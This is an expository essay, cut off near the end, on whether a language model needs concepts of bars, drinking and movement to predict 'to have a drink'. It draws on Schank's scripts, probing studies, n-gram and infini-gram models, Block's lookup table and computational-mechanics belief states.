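# Does Predicting the Next Word Require Concepts of Objects and Actions?

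## The sentence, the predictor and what it would mean to represent a bar

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Today's chatbots and writing assistants are built on such programs. After "He went to the bar", a language model will put a high probability on "to have a drink". A person who finishes the sentence the same way can explain that a bar sells drinks, that people go there to drink them, and that a man who has gone there is there. Linguists, philosophers and engineers disagree about whether the model needs anything comparable, some internal stand-in for bars, drinking or going somewhere. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they mean different things by "represent", "concept" and "must".

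### How the prediction works

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In its example, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

Before any prediction, a program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In every layer the list belonging to a token takes in information from the tokens before it. Researchers call the list that the model computes for a token at a given layer a hidden state. By the last layer, the hidden state at "bar" can reflect "He" and "went" as well as the word itself, and the model makes its prediction from that final state,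 as Andreas explained in *Language Models as World Models* (2024), a lecture to a summer course. It computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(w | text so far) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here w is the token in question and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

The phrase "to have a drink" is at least four tokens long, so the model assigns a probability to each token in turn. If "to" gets 0.4 after "He went to the bar", then "have" gets 0.3, "a" 0.7 and "drink" 0.8 (all invented figures), the whole phrase has a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.07, which is high for four words. The word "bar" affects the last prediction most, because "to have a" could just as easily follow "He went to the barber".

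During training, a program feeds the model real text and computes a loss at each position, −log p(next token), where the next token is the one the writer used. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.8 for the right token gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that govern its calculations, in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over a vast body of text. The formula has no terms for bars, people or movement. If a model learns to represent a bar, it does so because the representation lowered the loss, or as a by-product of something else that did.

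The assistants that people use in 2026 are trained on more than next-word prediction on text. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points out that developers increasingly include other kinds of data in the initial training. Afterwards they usually tune the model on instructions paired with good responses and on human preferences, which changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. An assistant's abilities with bars are therefore weak evidence about what next-word prediction produces by itself. The question about concepts concerns the predictor, which researchers call a base model when its only training is the loss above applied to text. What images and feedback add to the argument is a separate question.

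### An explicit representation of the sentence

In the 1970s some researchers in artificial intelligence wrote down by hand what they thought a program needed in order to understand such a sentence. Their notation is out of fashion, but it gives a clear picture of what a representation that is not made of words would contain. Schank (1975), in *The Primitive ACTs of Conceptual Dependency*, argued that memory cannot store propositions as words. People can say one thing in many ways, and one word can mean several things ("bar" can also be a metal rod or the legal profession). He proposed a canonical form, in which sentences with the same meaning get the same structure, and he built it from twelve primitive acts. "Go" becomes PTRANS, a transfer of physical location, in which the actor moves himself. "Have a drink" becomes INGEST, the taking of an object into an animal's body. The verb "have"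 drops out, much as "take" does in Schank's own example "take an aspirin", which is also an INGEST and has nothing to do with acquiring property. The sentence and its continuation then look roughly like this:

```
PTRANS   actor: he   object: he        from: (unknown)   to: the bar
INGEST   actor: he   object: a drink   to: inside his body, by the mouth
```

The notation is meant to let a program draw inferences. *Conceptual Dependency and Its Descendants* (Lytinen, 1992) explains that PTRANS implies the object was at the "from" location beforehand and is at the "to" location afterwards. The same rule covers flying, driving, walking and falling. Schank also used inferences to choose the primitives, adding a new act only if it allowed inferences that no existing act did.

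A PTRANS does not by itself lead to an INGEST, however. To connect such events, Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, introduced the script, a stored sequence of the typical events in a familiar situation. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand*, from the same year, sets out a script for a restaurant. The customer goes in (PTRANS), sits down, looks at the menu, orders, receives the food, eats it (INGEST), pays, and goes out (PTRANS again). Each step creates the conditions for the next, so the script is a causal chain. A bar script would need only small changes. A program with this script could match "He went to the bar" to the opening PTRANS and expect the INGEST to follow. Schank wrote of sentences setting up expectations about what is likely to follow in a text, which is like next-word prediction but in units larger than a word.

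A script also needs conditions for when it applies. In Schank's example, "Fuel oil was delivered to the restaurant", the word "restaurant" only names a place, so the script for eating there does not fit. Similarly, "bar" only names a place when a plumber goes to the bar with a wrench.

Lytinen wrote in 1992 that no one seemed to take seriously the idea that a dozen primitives underlie all languages, but the habit of building representations around inferences survived. Andreas uses a more recent relative of the scheme, a graph with a node for each person and thing in a story and links for relations such as being at the store or owning a toy. When Janet gives Jack the toy, the graph changes to show that she no longer has it, though this isn't stated in the text. Andreas adds that a neural network has no place to store a graph like this. It could still hold the same facts in its hidden states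 in some other form. In its serious version, the claim that a language model represents the man at the bar means that its hidden states hold such facts about him.

A table of which words follow which can complete the sentence as well as the script does. Someone could build one by recording every word that follows "the bar to" in a large collection of text and turning the counts into probabilities, which is essentially what an n-gram model does. In a big enough collection, "have" will rank high after "the bar to", and so will "drink" after "the bar to have a". But the table has separate entries for "the pub to" and "the bar to", so examples of one don't improve its predictions for the other. No entry records that the man has moved. If someone asks whether he is still at home, a program with Schank's notation can apply the rule for PTRANS, whereas the table can only supply the words that usually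 follow a question of that form. The two may give identical probabilities for the original sentence, so a good continuation of one sentence is not evidence of whether a system has concepts of objects and actions.

### When a hidden state represents something

People in machine learning often call any hidden state a "representation", whatever it does. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this as engineering shorthand but object when someone uses it to support large claims about models capturing the structure of reality. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a stricter notion from the philosophy of cognitive science. On her account, a pattern of hidden states represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task,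 and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Carrying information is the easiest condition to meet. Smoke carries information about fire and thermometers about temperature, to take two examples from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Researchers look for information in a model with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read a property off hidden states. For bars, they might collect thousands of sentences, label each by whether someone ends up in a place that serves alcohol, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Harding connects the probe's success to a standard measure from information theory, the mutual information between a property Z and the hidden states h:

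I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the hidden state h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The probe's expected loss cannot fall below H(Z | h), so an expected loss well below H(Z) guarantees that the hidden states remove a good part of the uncertainty.

This is limited evidence, because the words "went to the bar" already carry information about where the man is. A hidden state that merely preserves the words carries that information too, and a powerful probe could compute the man's location from it. Andreas keeps his probes very simple for that reason. A correlation also doesn't establish what a state represents. Landau and Keren describe a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A brain state that occurs when a dog is in view also correlates with a certain pattern of reflected light, and a horse may trigger it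 in bad light. Similarly, a hidden state that correlates with bars in text will also correlate with the word "bar", with evenings and with beer.

To find out whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, researchers have to intervene by changing the state and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. Harding's test reduces the information about one property, leaves the state otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the model does worse. One of her examples is "The man with the children ___ at us". If a model gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave" because it represents the grammatical number of the nouns, removing that information should make the two forms about equally likely. In the bar sentence, removing the information about the kind of place the man has gone to should lower the probability of "drink" towards its value after "He went somewhere to have a". Removing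 the information is hard because nobody knows how the later layers extract it, so Harding asks that the change defeat every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for them. Leaving the rest of the state unchanged is also hard, because one hidden state carries many properties and removing one may damage another.

A representation, unlike a natural sign such as smoke, can be wrong. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so, so a state that did no more than carry information could never misrepresent. Suppose a model reads "The gymnast chalked her hands and went to the bar to", its hidden states represent the bar as a place to drink, and its later layers raise the probability of "order". The misrepresentation explains the bad prediction. Harding includes the possibility of error as a condition because it allows such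 explanations. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own, so the condition does not belong in a list of tests. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for identifying beliefs. The disagreement makes little practical difference. If researchers can set a hidden state to the wrong kind of place and the model then continues the text accordingly, they have shown both use and the possibility of error. Harding describes the three conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

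### What word meanings let people do

A hidden state could pass all these tests and still fall well short of a concept. It might detect drinking places, with occasional errors, and raise the probability of "drink", but do nothing else. A reasonable working definition of a concept is an internal structure that stands for a kind of thing or action and supports inferences across many wordings.

Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, set a fuller standard. They defend the view that a word's meaning is a pointer to a person's concepts, and that hearing the word gives access to what the person knows. They imagine a woman who says she cannot come to a reception because of Fred, then explains that Fred is her dog. Her listener can fill in that dogs need feeding and letting out, though she has mentioned neither. They list five kinds of behaviour that any account of word meaning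 has to support. The examples in the middle column are theirs, and the last column applies the same abilities to bars.

| What word meanings let people do | Lake and Murphy's example | With a bar |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a scene in view, or understand such a description | "That knife is in the wrong place." | Remarking that the bar across the street looks shut |
| Choose words to suit their desires, goals or plans | "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter." | Being thirsty and asking a stranger for the nearest bar |
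| Respond properly to instructions and requests | "Pick up the knife carefully." | Going to the bar when a friend says "Wait for me there" |
| Produce and understand new combinations of concepts | "That's a real apartment dog." | Working out what a "library bar" might be |
| Change their beliefs because of what someone says | "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals." | Hearing that the bar has stopped serving alcohol, and no longer expecting beer |

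They do not claim the list is complete, but they believe that a model that lacks any of these abilities would fall far short of human understanding. They judged that the systems of the time matched human ratings of word similarity fairly well but did badly on much of the rest. Models have changed a great deal since 2020, and that assessment is now more out of date than the list.

The test is also partly unfair to a text predictor. A program without a camera or limbs cannot describe the scene in front of it or pick up a knife, however much it has learned about knives. But its word probabilities can show how it handles new combinations and changed beliefs. After "The bar had given up alcohol. He went there to have a", a model with a usable concept of a bar should shift probability from "beer" to "coffee", even if no such bar appeared in its training text.

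### What "must" could mean

Someone who says that a model must have the concept of a bar to predict "to have a drink" may mean that it is logically impossible for any system to get the probabilities right without the concept. An imaginary table that lists the right probabilities after every possible text casts doubt on this claim, because it seems to contain nothing but those probabilities.

The more modest, practical claim covers only predictors small enough to build, which must succeed across varied text, including sentences nobody has written before. Such a predictor can't store a table of everything, so it has to use something more compact. Whether that amounts to a concept is debatable.

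Another claim is that the models companies and universities have trained do contain such structures. Finding one in a model shows that training can produce it, but not that it had to be there, since some other model might manage without it. A proof that every compact and accurate predictor needs a certain structure would apply even to compact, accurate models that no one has examined.

A model might also represent some parts of the sentence and not others. A bar is a kind of place, drinking is an action, and going is a change of location. Writers mention bars and drinks together so often that a predictor would almost certainly learn the link, in whatever form it stores it. It is less likely to learn the movement from this sentence, because "He stayed at the bar to have a drink" is as ordinary as "He went to the bar to have a drink", and a predictor that ignored the verb would lose little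 accuracy on either. The verb matters more for predicting later sentences. Suppose the man is in his hotel room when the story opens, then goes to the bar, and the next sentence is "A minute later the maid knocked on the door of his room." A predictor that had not tracked where he went might well predict that he answers the door.

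## How far counting word sequences goes

An n-gram model turns its counts of what followed the last n−1 words into probabilities by a simple division:

P(w | last n−1 words) = count(last n−1 words followed by w) / count(last n−1 words)

An n-gram model treats each word as an arbitrary label. If "bar" were replaced with "xq7" throughout the training text and the prompt, the probabilities would stay the same. The model has nothing that anyone would call a concept of a bar, so its correct predictions don't require one.

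### Completing the sentence from counts

Suppose that a large collection of text yields the following counts, which are invented, for a model that looks at the last five words.

| Last five words | Times they occur | Next word | Times it follows | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He went to the bar | 2,000 | to | 800 | 0.4 |
| went to the bar to | 1,000 | have | 300 | 0.3 |
| to the bar to have | 800 | a | 560 | 0.7 |
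| the bar to have a | 700 | drink | 560 | 0.8 |

The product of the probabilities is about 0.07, the same as in the earlier example of a language model. By the last row, the model no longer has access to "He went", so it would make exactly the same prediction after "He stayed at the bar to have a".

The method works poorly when the text contains few or no examples of a sequence. Suppose "the speakeasy to have a" occurs four times, three times before "cocktail" and once before "dance". The formula then gives "drink" a probability of zero, so if "drink" comes next, the loss, −log 0, is infinite. Smoothing avoids this by taking a little probability from the words that did occur and spreading it over the rest. The simplest version adds one to every count. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, "drink" would rise from zero to 1/50,004, but "cocktail" would fall from 0.75 to 4/50,004, so practical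 methods take away much less.

Another remedy is backing off. When a word has a count of zero after the full context, the model drops the earliest word of the context and looks up the count again. Here it would drop "the", find the same four examples, then drop "speakeasy" and be left with "to have a". Plenty of text contains "to have a drink", but plenty also contains "to have a baby" and "to have a look", and the model has dropped the only word that pointed towards drinking. (The probabilities also need rescaling, because they may come from contexts of different lengths and no longer add up to one.) A person who knows that a speakeasy is a kind of bar would use the examples about bars, but the table stores those under separate entries.

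### Matching the longest run of words

For decades n-gram models rarely went beyond n = 5, mostly because the tables were too large. A table of all the five-token sequences in 1.4 trillion tokens of text would fill 28 terabytes, and the size grows almost exponentially with n. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) replaces the table with the text itself and an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All the places where "went to the bar to" occurs are then next to one another in the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. This takes about 20 milliseconds for a phrase of any length, and its indexes cover 5 trillion tokens.

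With no limit on n, the model can use the longest run of words at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the training text. It backs off to a shorter run only when the whole run is missing. In the speakeasy example, it would stop at the four matches and give "drink" a probability of zero, because "drink" follows none of them.

To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues indexed 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, after removing documents that overlapped too much with the test material. They counted a prediction as correct if the model assigned a probability above 0.5 to the token the writer used. The model was correct for 47% of tokens in human-written text, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same data. When the matching run was at least 15 tokens long, the model was correct more than 75% of the time.

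Nearly half is a lot for a program that only looks up strings, though some of the tokens are easy. The model did well at finishing words that span several tokens, such as "hippopotamus", and at common phrases and the later parts of names. It did poorly at the first token of a name, which often depends on a fact. "To have a drink" is a common phrase, so the example sentence is the kind of text that counting predicts best.

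The lookup's exact record of what people have written also supplied information that neural models of the time lacked. When Liu and colleagues took weighted averages of its probabilities and those of various neural models, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) fell by up to 73% compared with the neural models alone. Even a model with 70 billion weights improved.

### How much of a neural model's behaviour counts can describe

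Neural language models may themselves be doing something close to counting. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested how far simple counts from the training text could reproduce the predictions of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. His several hundred rules are more flexible than ordinary n-grams. Each rule takes up to seven tokens of context and keeps each token, deletes it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches anything. Given "the crowded bar to have a", one rule deletes "crowded" and counts what follows "the bar to have a". Another replaces "crowded" with a wildcard and counts what follows "the [any word] bar to have a".

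Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4, and compared its predictions with those of the rules on stories it had not seen. The best rule and the transformer had the same top prediction in 79% of cases. For a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

Nguyen got these figures by choosing the best rule separately for every prediction, after seeing the transformer's probabilities. With several hundred candidates, one will often come close. When he fixed a single rule in advance (use the longest context, up to seven tokens, that occurs in the training text), agreement fell to 57% on TinyStories and 44% on Wikipedia. He calls the results a description of the model's behaviour, not an explanation, because an explanation would predict which rule applies before anyone sees the transformer's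 probabilities. The study does not identify what in the transformer has the effect of keeping "bar" and disregarding "crowded". If the model has anything like a concept of a bar, that concept could be involved in this selection.

The agreement isn't merely an accident of having many rules, because longer rules also came closer to the transformer's full set of probabilities. Nguyen measured the gap between the two sets on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The average gap between the transformer and the best rule was 0.74 when the rules could use one token of context and 0.27, which is still sizeable, when they could use seven. Nguyen thinks the best models clearly go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. He speculates that a similar analysis might work for these models if the rules counted categories of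 words instead of individual tokens. Such a rule could pool "bar", "pub" and "speakeasy", which would make it harder to say that the model had no concept of a drinking place.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 saved copies of models from different points in training to see how this resemblance to counting develops. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights and included transformers and two other kinds of network. All went through the same phases. At first, the probability a model gave to a word mostly followed how common the word was. Then it came to resemble the probability from a count of word pairs, then of three-word sequences, and so on up to five words, the longest sequences they measured. As the predictions moved towards the longer sequences,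 they moved away from the shorter ones, and they moved further in larger models.

Michaelov and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the models' log-probabilities three simple quantities could explain: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity to the words before it. They measured similarity with lists of numbers that other programs had derived from which words tend to appear near each other. Early in training, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The share later fell, but after the first few steps of training it never dropped below half. It fell most in the largest models, which by then scored higher than the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the largest models had begun to use more complex cues.

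Predictions that correlate with 5-gram counts could come from a model that has concepts or from one that has none, so the correlation doesn't show that at least half of what a language model does is counting. A bartender who knew everything about bars would also make predictions that correlate with these counts, because people write "drink" after "the bar to have a" for the same reasons that she would expect it. The remaining variation is just as hard to interpret, since some of it may come from sequences longer than five words. The phases do show that models of very different designs learn short word sequences first, so a model that has had little training may complete the bar sentence from those alone.

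### Scripts from co-occurrence

Scripts seem harder to recover by counting. The events of an evening in a bar may be several sentences apart, with other matter in between, and writers do not mention them all. But a program can count events instead of neighbouring words. In 2008 Chambers and Jurafsky, in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, did this with about a million news articles. They picked out verbs that shared a participant, whom they called the protagonist, and recorded whether the protagonist was the subject or the object of each. Then they scored every pair of events by its pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two events occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

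pmi(e₁, e₂) = log [ P(e₁, e₂) / (P(e₁) P(e₂)) ]

When the program was given a person who pleaded, admitted something and was convicted, the next event it suggested for the story was that he was sentenced, followed by his being paroled, fired, indicted or fined. No one had written a script for a prosecution. The program found the pattern in the articles just by adding up scores for pairs of events.

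The test removed one event from a real news story and had the program rank every candidate for the gap. In 740 such tests, the missing verb ranked on average 1,160th in a list of about 9,000. A version that counted verbs in the same article, whether or not they shared a protagonist, ranked it 1,826th on average. Keeping track of who is involved therefore helped a good deal, though neither rank is impressive. The counts also relied on categories, such as subject, object and same person, that did not come from counting. A parser found the subjects and objects, another program worked out which names and pronouns referred to the same person, and a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples put the events in order.

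In *Script Induction as Language Modeling*, Rudinger, Rastogi and colleagues (2015) ran the same kind of test on a larger scale, with 12,452 possible events, and added a baseline that ignored the story and always ranked events by how common they were. The baseline did better than the method based on mutual information, placing the missing event 400th on average compared with 1,115th. Dividing by frequency makes the method favour rare events, which can produce striking lists of related verbs but is a handicap when the missing event is usually a common one.

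A small language model, trained to predict each event from the two before it, did better than either, with an average rank of 294. It learned a list of numbers for every event rather than storing a table of counts. Rudinger and colleagues concluded that either language models are a better way to learn scripts than the older methods, or filling in a missing event is a poor test of whether a system knows a script. The baseline gives some reason to believe the second, since a fixed list of common events gets as far as 400th. The improvement from 400th to 294th is therefore a better guide to what the language model learned from context than its rank alone, and even that improvement does not require an ordered script of the kind Schank described.

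*Learning to predict script events from domain-specific text* (Rudinger, Demberg and colleagues, 2015) studied the restaurant script itself, using 143 stories from Dinners from Hell, a website to which people sent accounts of terrible restaurant meals. The best model ranked the missing events slightly better on average than the frequency baseline (272nd against 298th), but the baseline more often had the right event among its top 50. In one story, a restaurant gives a family so many pizzas that they barely have room at the table to eat. When the researchers had the model pick the three events that went together best, it selected deciding on a restaurant, having pizza and having room.

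The model recorded each event as a verb and the protagonist's role in it, without the object, so it treated having pizza and having room as the same event. It would also treat "have a drink" and "have a row" as the same. Schank's notation drops "have" from "have a drink" and represents the drinking with an INGEST, whereas this model drops the drink and keeps the uninformative verb. Adding the objects would separate these cases, as the researchers point out, but would leave fewer examples of each. N-gram models have the same difficulty with longer contexts, because more specific entries are more accurate but apply less often.

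### A table with every answer in it

Unlimited storage would remove the difficulty. In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine of this sort to argue against the idea that behaving intelligently is all there is to intelligence. Programmers write down and store every sensible conversation that fits into a fixed length of time. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought that it would have about as much intelligence as a toaster and that any intelligence the conversation showed would belong to the programmers.

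The imaginary table of right probabilities is a similar machine for next-word prediction. It predicts perfectly without having any concepts, so on the strictest reading of "must", accurate prediction does not logically require the predictor to have them. Whoever filled in the table does seem to have needed to know about bars, since counting could not supply the entries for texts that nobody has written. But that concerns how the table was made, and it would make the same predictions if its entries had been filled in by sheer luck.

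The argument works only because the table is imaginary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible contexts of 20 words, compared with an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of those contexts are gibberish and could be left out. But if, very roughly, only ten words could reasonably come next at each point, there would still be 10²⁰ contexts, and a text of 5 trillion tokens can contain at most one in 20 million of them. Twenty words may also be too few, because the next word can depend on something that happened pages earlier.

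Block could accept all this, since his point was about what intelligence is, not what anyone could build. But it matters a great deal for the practical reading of "must", because any predictor that someone can build will lack an entry for most of the contexts it meets. How well it predicts therefore depends on how it handles those contexts.

### "He had been sober for ten years"

With one more sentence in front, the example becomes "He had been sober for ten years. He went to the bar to have a". A reader's expectations change. The man may be about to order a soda water or have a word with the owner. Or this may be the night he starts drinking again. People write stories about nights like that, so "drink" could well remain the most likely next word. Even then, a good predictor should change its probabilities for this word, and change them more for the sentences that follow.

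An infini-gram model finds the longest run of words at the end of the prompt that also occurs in its training text. Suppose the longest match is "He went to the bar to have a". The model then gives "drink" exactly the same probability as before, because the calculation leaves out the sentence about being sober. If the training text contained both sentences word for word, the model would use both, but changing "ten years" to "eleven years" would probably break the match.

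Nguyen's wildcards could in principle skip the intervening words and connect "sober" to the prediction. But "sober" is about thirteen tokens back, and his rules cover only seven. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible rules and leaves fewer examples for most of them. Giving extra weight to words related to the context, as in the third quantity Michaelov and colleagues measured, could make matters worse. People often write "sober" and "drink" near each other, so the new sentence would make "drink" more likely for the wrong reason. Michaelov and colleagues cite evidence that larger neural models also keep favouring words related to the context, even where those words don't belong.

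"Sober" affects the prediction only through what it implies about a particular man. If the story begins "His sister had been sober for ten years", the word is just as close to "bar" and just as strongly associated with drink, but it should affect the prediction of his order much less. Predicting well in both cases requires some way of connecting the sobriety to the person who goes to the bar.

A thousand correct completions would be little better evidence of a concept than one if each had a close match in the training text. Correct predictions are more informative in contexts without a close match, and such contexts are common. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the longest match for a typical token was six tokens long, so for about half the tokens, the preceding seven tokens appeared nowhere in 360 billion tokens of text. A predictor that stays accurate in these contexts must use something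 that different wordings have in common, but the success of counting word sequences elsewhere doesn't show what that is.

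## What accurate prediction forces a model to distinguish

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought a predictor could only become accurate on unfamiliar text by learning about the world that produced it. He argued for this in a conversation with Jensen Huang of NVIDIA the day after GPT-4 came out. According to the transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asked Huang to imagine the last page of a detective novel full of characters and clues. The detective gathers everyone together and announces that he will now name the criminal, and the next word is the name. Sutskever argued that the better a network predicts such words, the better it understands the text. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said more generally that predicting a token well means understanding the reality that led to it.

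The example is well chosen, because counts of short word sequences can't supply the culprit's name. But a model can do fairly well without solving the crime, since a novel has only a handful of suspects and the culprit is rarely the first person the police arrest. Solving the crime also reduces the average loss very little. With eight equally likely suspects, a guess has an expected loss of log 8, or about 2.1 nats, while a certain and correct answer has a loss of zero. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that difference is about 0.00002 nats per token. (The true difference may be larger, since a reader who suspects the right person will also predict some of the earlier pages better.) Because training lowers the average loss, a model could become very good at predicting novels long before it could identify the culprit.

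Sutskever said that the more accurately a model predicts, the more detailed its picture of the world becomes. That leaves open which details a predictor needs and how much each one improves its accuracy, but both questions have mathematical answers.

### Which texts a predictor has to tell apart

Computational mechanics is a theory, developed by physicists, of the structure in sequences of events. Its central idea is a way of sorting pasts, where a past is everything in the sequence up to now. Two pasts belong together if every possible future is as probable after one as after the other:

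P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂), for every future

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) calls each of the resulting groups a causal state, using "causal" in the very weak sense that one kind of event regularly follows another. It proves that someone who knows only the causal state can predict the future as well as someone who knows the whole past. It also proves that no coarser grouping predicts as well. If a group contains pasts that call for different predictions, the best single prediction for the group is an average of them, which is wrong for at least some of its members. Any grouping that predicts as well as the causal states must therefore consist of those states or subdivisions of them, apart from cases with zero probability.

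A perfect predictor must distinguish pasts that lead to different futures, and this holds even for the imaginary table with every answer in it. The table also separates an enormous number of pasts that lead to the same future, because it gives every past its own row. So perfect prediction doesn't logically require a system to group anything together, and grouping "the bar", "the pub" and "the speakeasy" is much of what a concept of a drinking place would do. A predictor of feasible size has to group pasts somehow, and the causal states are the coarsest grouping it can use without losing accuracy.

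Causal states separate texts by style as well as meaning. "He went to the pub" and "He went to the boozer" describe a man going to the same kind of place, but a writer who chooses "boozer" will probably continue in an informal style. The two sentences therefore give slightly different probabilities for the rest of the text and belong to different causal states.

### A pub, a court and a gym

No one can list the probabilities of all future texts, so the hidden situation that a text describes is easier to work with. Suppose that when someone writes "He went to the bar", the bar is in a pub with probability 0.90, in a court with probability 0.06 and in a gym with probability 0.04. "To have a drink" follows half the time when the bar is in a pub and never otherwise, so its overall probability is 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45. These figures are invented, and the chance of a drink is higher than in the earlier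 examples to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose the text now begins with "The barrister stood up", a sentence that a writer would include with a probability of 0.001 if the bar is in a pub, 0.2 if it is in a court and 0 if it is in a gym. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products, which here is 0.0129.

| Where the bar is | Probability before | Likelihood of the new sentence | Product | Probability after |
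|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pub | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.07 |
| Court | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.93 |
| Gym | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "to have a drink" falls to 0.07 × 0.5, or about 0.035. The three numbers in the last column form a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden situations that could have produced the text so far.

A predictor that just had to give a probability for "to have a drink" would need only the probability of the pub. A language model needs all three probabilities because the text may instead continue with "to address the judge" or "to do ten pull-ups", and because a later sentence may mention a wig, a jury or a pair of gloves. All of these predictions can draw on the same belief state. This is the best reason to think that accurate prediction across varied text leads towards concepts, because the working definition of a concept is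 mostly a state that supports inferences across many wordings.

However, the predictor can hold this information in another form. Before the barrister appears, the odds of pub against court are 15 to 1. The new sentence multiplies them by 0.001/0.2, or 0.005, to give 0.075 to 1. In natural logarithms, multiplying by 0.005 means subtracting 5.3. A network could therefore keep a running total, subtract 5.3 when a barrister stands up, and use the total to raise or lower the probabilities of a few hundred words. This would work exactly as well as the probabilities in the table. Someone who expects a concept of a court to include what courts are for would find the running total rather limited.

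### What ignoring a distinction costs

A real model keeps only part of the information in a text. Let X be the past, Y the future and Z whatever summary of X the predictor keeps. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) proves that the lowest expected log loss anyone can reach from Z is H(Y | Z), the same kind of remaining uncertainty that limits a probe. From the whole past, the lowest is H(Y | X). Since Z contains nothing that isn't in X, the difference is

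H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X | Z)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, or how much information about Y the whole past adds to the summary. *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) derives the same quantity as the penalty for losing information when one system passes it to another. This quantity is zero only if the summary keeps every difference in the past that affects the probabilities of Y.

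Suppose a predictor ignores the barrister and always gives "to have a drink" a probability of 0.45. In the 1.3% of texts where the barrister stands up, the right probability is 0.035, and the mistake adds about 0.45 to the expected loss. In the other texts, the right probability is 0.455, and the mistake adds almost nothing. On average, ignoring the barrister adds about 0.006 to the loss. A small model with little spare capacity might do better to use it for a more common distinction, even though its predictions about barristers would then be badly wrong.

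The requirement also depends on how the predictions are scored. Both 0.45 and 0.035 are below a half, so a program that only had to guess whether the phrase would follow could answer "no" both times and ignore the barrister. Under log loss, ignoring the barrister would make its score worse. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) proves that, for predictions with two possible outcomes, a summary from which the right probability cannot be recovered always leads to extra log loss.

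The same formula applies to movement. Suppose again that the man is in his hotel room and then goes to the bar. If nothing later in the text depends on where he is, I(Y; X | Z) is zero for a summary that omits his location, so omitting it doesn't increase the loss. But if the maid then knocks on his door, his location affects what follows. Suppose that one continuation in fifty depends on whether he is in the room, and that in those cases a predictor without his location gives a probability of 0.5 to something it could have predicted with certainty. The extra loss is log 2, or 0.69, in those cases and 0.014 on average, which is more than the extra loss from ignoring the barrister.

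What the predictor needs here is the man's location, and it can get this from "He was now at the bar" as easily as from "He went to the bar". Motion comes in through the change. In computational mechanics, the rule for updating a belief state η after a token x is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ 1)

Here η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden situation. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of situations, the probability that the first turns into the second while producing x. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the new probabilities, and dividing by it makes them add up to one. If "went to the bar" were a single token, its table would move probability from every other location to the bar. The tables for "walked to the bar" and "staggered to the bar" would do almost the same, so a predictor could be more compact if it used one rule for all three, much as Schank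 used PTRANS for every kind of travel. But it could also use a cruder rule, such as taking the last place named after "to" as the man's location. That rule would wrongly place him at the bar after "He went to the bar, found it shut and came back", and how much this increases prediction error depends on how often people write such sentences.

### Belief states in small transformers

All this describes an ideal predictor. To see what trained models do, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. These are imaginary machines that move at random among a few hidden states and produce a token with each move. The transformers received only the tokens. The researchers knew how each machine worked, so they could use the update rule to calculate the correct belief state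 for every sequence and look for it in the transformer's activations.

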